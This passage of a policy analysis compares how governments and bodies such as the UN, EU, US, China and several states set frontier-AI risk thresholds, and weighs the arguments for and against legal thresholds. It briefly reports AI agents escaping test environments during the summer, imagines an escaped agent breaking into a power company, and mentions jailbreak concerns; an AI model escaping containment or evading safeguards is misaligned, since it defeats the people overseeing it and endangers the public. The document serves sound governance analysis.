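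A red line can also apply to what people do with AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments could probably agree on that ban quickly, because a treaty already prohibits the weapons. The ban would add little protection unless it also required developers to test whether their models could help make such weapons and to guard against misuse.

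### What the UN process adds

Amodei was speaking at a high-level meeting of the Security Council on 23 September, two days after the Norwegian and Finnish appeal. The UN already had two AI bodies, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who report on the evidence every year. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with sessions scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

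Neither the panel nor the dialogue can set a threshold, because the panel's reports inform policy without prescribing it and the dialogue is a place for discussion. The panel could still help define one, for example by assessing which test results are good evidence of real danger. A government would find it harder to dismiss a threshold based on the panel's findings as a rival's attempt to gain an advantage.

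Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. He also called for licensing of frontier AI, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Developers would then need permission before going ahead, which would make a threshold a condition of doing business.

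OpenAI's Altman told the same meeting that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. He also wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, which would supply part of the missing definition. Amodei wanted evaluation and verification systems that let states assess frontier models. The heads of two leading developers therefore supported most of the steps that come before a decision. In Xinhua's account, neither proposal includes a test result that would make the speaker's own company stop.

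According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared global governance. The Security Council is the only UN body that could order states to act when a threshold is crossed, and either country could veto such an order because both are permanent members.

China's government can support global governance in general more easily than it can carry it out, because general support does not require accepting foreign evaluators at a Chinese developer. It had not signed the September call, which asks for independent evaluators with sufficient access.

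### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more progress with each other than through the UN. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and their governments described the outcome differently. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America,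 in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), found no mention of that agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

The two governments seem to agree on the principle of human control, but neither has published a way to check it. Under Bessent's version, an officer is "involved" in the decision whether they spend three seconds approving a target that an AI system has chosen or an hour examining the evidence. The agreement he described also concerns the military use of AI, so it would not apply to a company whose new model can attack hospitals.

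The incident channel is the most useful part for thresholds because it could become the reporting step between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company's test and breaks into an American power company. American officials might mistake the accident for an attack if no one warned them. A warning would let them cut off the agent and ask for its activity logs. Both governments would need to agree in advance which incidents to report and how soon. They could later add test results, which would warn each government before any harm occurred.

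### The objection that the call is too weak

CeSIA's complaint about the Paris Declaration also applies to the September call. Governments that commit only to "explore" an institution can keep that commitment just by discussing it. The call sets no deadline for judging whether they have failed, and no threshold for judging when the institution should have met.

Its defenders can point to the nuclear precedent as evidence that a modest body can gain powers as governments learn to trust it. Belfield recalls that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s, about 13 years after its founding. But if an AI agency developed at that pace, the models it was meant to govern would be obsolete long before it finished drafting its inspection rules.

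More seriously, such a body may not work without the United States and China. Scholefield and colleagues think their treaty needs both to be effective. Belfield considers an agency of American allies without China more likely, but his plan still depends on the United States, which has since rejected international controls. Even if the 20 governments on the launch list agreed on a sound threshold, they would have no authority over the laboratories where models are most likely to cross it. Strict limits on their own developers alone would slow companies that are already behind.

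They could still do much of the early work. Their institutes can agree on tests and run them on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Norway has already begun working with Britain on this. In the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November, ministers agreed to explore sharing testing and evaluation methods and making their approaches to international governance more compatible. The statement creates no legal obligations, but any tests that come out of it could also serve Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact.

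The signatories control access to their own markets and have a little leverage over the supply of chips. Belfield considers five places essential to making advanced chips (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), and of these only the Netherlands is on the launch list. The Dutch government could refuse to export chipmaking machines to countries that ignore a crossed threshold, but that would cut off chipmakers in allied countries, and it is unlikely to do so without US agreement.

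## What the cases share, and the arguments for and against

The table compares the main cases by the five parts of a usable threshold. It leaves out the three bills in Congress because none of them is law.

| Case | What it measures | Value | Who measures | What follows | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministers' statement (2024) | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human control | None | Nobody named | Work on shared thresholds | Nobody |
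| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Whatever each company chooses | The company's choice | The company | Safeguards, or no release | Only the company |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training compute, then capability tiers | 10^25 FLOP; the company sets the tiers | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | Risk assessment, mitigation, incident reports | The European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023–2025) | Training compute; speed of computing clusters | 10^26 operations for most models | The developer | Reports to the government | The federal government, until the revocation |
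| White House accord (2026) | Whether a company's controls work | None | An internal team and an outside auditor | The company fixes the problem | Nobody |
| California and New York | Training compute, revenue, size of a catastrophe | 10^26 operations; $500 million; more than 50 people or $1 billion | The developer | A published framework, which the company must follow; incident reports | State authorities |
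| South Korea | Training compute, technical level, breadth of risk | 10^26 FLOP; no number for the rest | The developer and the ministry | Risk assessment, submitted to the ministry | The ministry, with small fines |
| China's safety framework | Use, intelligence and scale of a system | Five levels, without numbers | The company, with possible official checks | Safeguards that match the level | Nobody directly, though officials may use it as a benchmark |
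| United Kingdom | Abilities that the AI Security Institute tests | None | The Institute, usually with the developer's consent | Nothing required | Nobody |
| Norwegian and Finnish call (2026) | Capabilities, not yet defined | None | Independent evaluators | Governments meet | Nobody |

### Numbers for scope, words for risk

Nearly every threshold value that these governments have put into law determines which companies have duties. The partial exception is the harm threshold in California and New York, which specifies how bad an event must be for a company's framework to address it. No government in the table has specified how likely a catastrophe may be before a developer must stop.

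In California, New York and South Korea, and under the White House accord, companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept. This is only partly true in the EU, where the Commission can overrule a company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that European developers must also set their own risk tolerance in advance, so they cannot raise it when a release is due.

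China and the UK do not fit the pattern. Neither has set a compute threshold for scope or a numerical limit on risk. In China, this leaves officials wide discretion.

Governments have occasionally tried to decide what risk is acceptable. Legislators in California and New York passed bans on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk", but California's governor vetoed the ban and New York's negotiated its removal. The US government judged a particular release too dangerous in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials were worried about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that could unlock the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed this. According to *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026), the government offered no clear process or standard of evidence, and it later lifted the restrictions.

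Governments find scope easier to fix partly because a developer knows its training compute in advance, but gets test results only after building the model and learns about effects on the public only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a regulator can hardly require care during training on the basis of a result that comes afterwards.

Training compute is harder for outsiders to verify than test results. An evaluator with access to a model can repeat a test, but someone has to monitor the developer's computers to confirm how much compute the training used.

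### Movement in both directions

Governments move unevenly from principles to thresholds. The United States had a compute threshold for less than fifteen months and now relies on an accord that Euronews described as self-policing in its headline, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. Over the same period, the EU gained the power to enforce its rules, and California went from a veto to a disclosure law. The governor who cast that veto now recommends a power to shut down dangerous models.

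Thresholds are easiest to reverse where one president or company can act alone, and hardest where several institutions have to agree, as in the EU. A threshold can also remain in use after the rule that introduced it is gone, as Biden's 10^26 figure has in California and New York.

Worries about growth and competition probably drove most of the retreats, and the summer's escapes from test environments probably drove much of the recent advance. If so, governments could retreat again after a year with few incidents, especially where the rules depend on one office-holder.

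People who want governments to set risk thresholds make five main claims. Each claim needs a separate answer, because someone can accept that companies change their own thresholds and still doubt that a government would set better ones.

### Companies can move lines they set themselves

A company is most tempted to change its threshold when a valuable product is about to cross it. Voluntary commitments that predate frontier AI safety frameworks have the same problem. Wildeford recalls in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google announced in 2018, after staff protests, that it would no longer develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the commitment in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Companies can withdraw such promises for any reason and face few immediate consequences unless governments and the public are paying attention.

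The best objection is that voluntary practice needs time to mature before it becomes law. Some early thresholds were badly designed, and companies could not have corrected them if they had been fixed in law. Wildeford cites the precedent of aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards through industry associations and these later formed the basis of federal rules. Legislators could see which practices worked before making them compulsory.

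A voluntary practice can also acquire some legal force without a new statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often considers what similar companies do. If most developers test before release whether their models can help people make biological weapons, a developer that skips the test may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. But a court considers this only after somebody has suffered harm and sued.

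The argument for waiting was stronger in 2024, when the Carnegie Endowment thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments. Its example timeline allowed one to two years for more organizations to publish their own commitments, followed by formal standards and outside audits. Regulation could follow once the practices had matured, conceivably within about two years, which would be around now.

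Only some of the practices have matured. Companies have several years' experience of writing frameworks and testing models before release, and the EU and California already require much of this by law. There is much less agreement on which results should stop a release. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep particular scores out of statutes, but not to let companies change their criteria after seeing the results.

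### Competition punishes the careful

Wildeford describes the race between developers as a prisoner's dilemma. If every company takes precautions, they all benefit from lower risk and greater public trust. But a company that skips precautions while its rivals take them can release sooner and spend less, so each has a reason to skip them whatever the others do. If they all skip them, they can all end up worse off than if they had all taken them.

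The developers partly acknowledge this. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's framework, which would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI considers other companies' behaviour when it assesses the risk its own model adds.

A legal threshold changes these incentives only if breaking it costs more than it gains. Suppose a company can release three months earlier by skipping a required safeguard, and the head start is worth $400 million. A fine deters the company, if money is all that matters to it, when:

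chance of being caught × fine > $400 million

California's maximum fine of $1 million would be far too small to deter a company, even if the state caught every offender. The EU's maximum, $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue, would be enough if the company expects to pay the full fine and puts its chance of being caught above about 27%. The value of the head start is invented, but the two maximum fines are so far apart that a different guess would rarely change the result. A power to withdraw the model could deter more than either fine because it would take away the head start.

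Opponents reply that rules burden innovation, and the harm may be hard to see because nobody can count the products that never appeared. Wildeford draws a warning from the US National Environmental Policy Act. Some full reviews under the act have taken more than four or five years, delaying clean energy projects that would have helped the environment. He also thinks driverless cars are probably already safer than human drivers but have spread slowly because regulators hold them to such high standards.

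The burden may also fall on the wrong companies. The Carnegie Endowment worries that responsible developers would comply while irresponsible ones continued without restraint. It suggests that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause releasing a company if a rival that ignored them was about to build a more capable model. Such a clause would protect a careful company from falling behind, but it would also weaken the commitment when the danger is greatest.

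Bommasani and colleagues answer part of the objection by arguing that companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use, so sharing it costs them comparatively little. They also argue that AI companies are still so secretive that they could disclose more without giving up much privacy, security or commercial advantage. This is a good defence of disclosure laws, but it does not show that delaying a release would be cheap.

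Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for rules that can delay a release, and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could exceed the minimum. This would limit how much developers could compete by being lax, without making them all follow the same detailed policy. It would not cover developers beyond the reach of the governments that adopted it.

### Acceptable risk is a public decision

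A developer collects most of the profit from a risky release, while people who never agreed to the risk would suffer much of the harm. In other industries, legislators often settle such conflicts themselves. Bommasani and colleagues mention a US law that limits lead in the accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million. A laboratory can measure the lead, and a toy company can't choose its own limit.

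No equivalent test exists for most dangers of frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues list defining acceptable risk in ways that are "meaningfully tied to harms" as an open problem. They also do not know which decision-making method would best handle conflicting aims when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

The strength of this objection depends on the danger. Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the wording of the three main companies into common minimum thresholds, with different results:

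| Danger | What they could produce | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | An estimate of expected yearly harm | Several inputs are still the researchers' own assumptions |
| Biological weapons | A list of the missing evidence | Too little data to justify a number |
| Automated AI research | A limit based on the rate of progress, which covers all three companies' wording | Someone must agree on how to measure progress and its normal pace |

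A government could therefore start setting thresholds now for automated research and cyberattacks. For biological weapons, it might do better to require certain tests and safeguards and fund the missing studies. If it left the decision to companies, they would face the same uncertainty about measurement, and they also have a financial interest in the answer.

Domino and Weedon object to the focus on catastrophe for a different reason. They ask what AI is doing to people and their rights now. They argue that someone, usually an institution with its own interests, chooses which harms to name and measure, so risk is not an objective property of a model. Technical terms such as "safeguards" then draw attention towards engineering and away from who is accountable and what victims are owed. For example, the independent investigators of the Hugging Face break-in described several human design decisions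 that had contributed to it, but treated governance as outside their scope.

Supporters of thresholds should concede part of this objection. The Carnegie Endowment itself says that commitments triggered by a capability work better against a small number of separate disasters than against harms that build up over many smaller incidents. A model that unfairly rejects a few job applicants at each of 10,000 companies may never cross a capability threshold, though the total harm could be large.

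But governments can use more than one kind of law. The EU and South Korea regulate both frontier models and sensitive uses such as recruitment. Older laws can also apply to AI. Wildeford mentions a political consultant who used a clone of President Biden's voice in calls that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire. US regulators fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 law on automated calls.

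For harms that grow with the number of users, a legislature could add a threshold based on how many people use a service. The EU's Digital Services Act already does this by putting stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Legislators would have to specify separately which rights those companies must protect and how an injured person can get redress.

The objection is stronger in practice because officials have limited time. If a small office works only on rare disasters, its wider legal powers will do little for people AI is already harming.

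### A trigger agreed beforehand allows faster action

The Carnegie Endowment's best argument for agreeing on triggers early is that people can do so without agreeing on when the danger will arrive. Suppose one official thinks that within a year AI will be able to guide a novice through making a weapon, and another thinks it will take 30 years. Both can accept a rule that applies only when a model has that ability. The first expects strict safeguards soon, while the second expects companies to pay for little more than tests for now. Developers can also plan, because a company that expects its models to reach the trigger in two years knows how long it has to improve its security.

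The American directive of June 2026 complicates the claim about speed, because it showed that a single government with broad enough powers may not need a trigger to act quickly. A trigger helps a group of governments more, because without one they would have to argue about what counts as dangerous during an emergency.

The usual objection is that numerical thresholds become outdated, which is why Qiao and colleagues put no compute figure in their definition of frontier AI. The Carnegie Endowment admits that today's commitments may later look ill-conceived, and that risks no one has thought of could matter more.

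Legislators can reduce this problem by letting officials amend the number, as the EU and South Korea do. They could also make each number expire after a year unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons, so that an outdated one does not stay in force merely because officials are busy.

Waiting to learn from an accident where the threshold should be is a poor alternative. Wildeford recalls that a dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911 and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. People can learn from a disaster of that size, but an AI catastrophe might do its damage everywhere at once and leave much less opportunity to pass a better law.

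### Companies need to know the rules

Companies that oppose strict limits may still want clear ones. In the Paris Declaration, as published by the Dutch government, governments and developers agreed on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Governments also recognized that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, partly to give AI companies legal certainty. A company that knows the rules can budget for compliance and design its tests before spending a billion dollars on a model.

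A company can also see from a published threshold exactly how far it can go. Bommasani and colleagues observe that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides companies into two groups. Models trained with 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP differ little in training compute, but only the second automatically falls under the EU's strictest duties. Companies may also decide that a rule does not apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that left this judgement to the companies it regulated. Many of them published nothing, which could keep the policy from having its intended effect.

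A developer that stays just below a compute threshold usually has to give up some of its model's ability. It can give up much less to stay below a capability threshold, because it can use a weak test or stop trying to draw out the model's abilities while the result is still low enough. Outside evaluators are therefore more important for capability thresholds than for compute thresholds.

Regulators can also make the step smaller. For example, a developer might have to notify the government at half the threshold, get an outside test at 80%, and adopt full safeguards only at the threshold itself. The EU's safety margins and its power to designate models below the compute line also help. These measures leave companies slightly less certain of their position, which is acceptable as long as the regulator publishes its reasons each time it uses its discretion.

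### The roles governments claim abroad

Governments also want to influence models that companies develop outside their borders. They claim five roles, which rest on very different powers.

| Role | What it involves | Who claims it | What supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Brings governments and companies together | South Korea in 2024, France, Norway, Finland and the UK | Invitations and the chairs of international groups |
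| Tester | Measures what a model can do | The UK and the United States | Expertise, and access that developers mostly grant voluntarily |
| Standard-setter | Writes rules or tests for others to follow | The EU, California, New York, China and the UK | Binding law in the EU and the two states; mostly persuasion for China's framework and Britain's tests |
| Verifier | Checks whether a company's or government's claims are true | The EU, and the institution proposed by Norway and Finland | Legal access in the EU; nothing yet for the institution |
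| Holder of a power to block | Keeps a model off the market or restricts access to it | The EU and the United States | The AI Act and export controls |

A government can convene talks on AI safety without having a leading AI company or a large market, which helps explain why smaller countries are prominent in this role. The host can choose the agenda but cannot make anyone sign an agreement. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that Britain had similar plans for the G20.

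Britain has the strongest claim to the role of tester, but it lacks the right a verifier needs to see evidence that a company would prefer to withhold. The President of Finland published a call for an institution that would "enable verification", which leaves open whether it would have its own inspectors or only help national ones.

The EU comes closest to being a real verifier, because the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models. Gao also describes channels for the public to complain about suspected violations and for people who work with AI providers to report them confidentially. Without these channels, officials could learn of a problem only from the company that caused it. But the office checks compliance with EU law, so it can't verify what China or the United States promises another government.

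Legally binding standards have more force than voluntary ones. The EU and South Korea both apply their laws to foreign companies, but South Korea's influence will remain small as long as no model meets its law's conditions. China's framework doesn't bind anyone abroad, but it may shape what Chinese companies do and therefore what they export.

Only the EU and the United States have shown substantial power to block leading models across borders. Under *Article 93*, as published online by the European Commission, the Commission must evaluate a model and find serious concern before it can request safety measures. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not repeat that condition, so the Commission may be freer to use its strongest measures than milder ones. A company would probably challenge this in court.

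The Commission had not used that power by early December. The United States has used its own power, but without a published standard. The EU's law is the better basis for shared thresholds because other governments can see the procedure and copy it. However, a recall from the European market would not stop a company from training or using the same model in California.

The governments asking most actively for international thresholds tend to have little power to enforce them, while the United States has that power but rejects international controls. The European Commission is the main exception, because its president signed the Norwegian and Finnish call and it can order a model off the European market.
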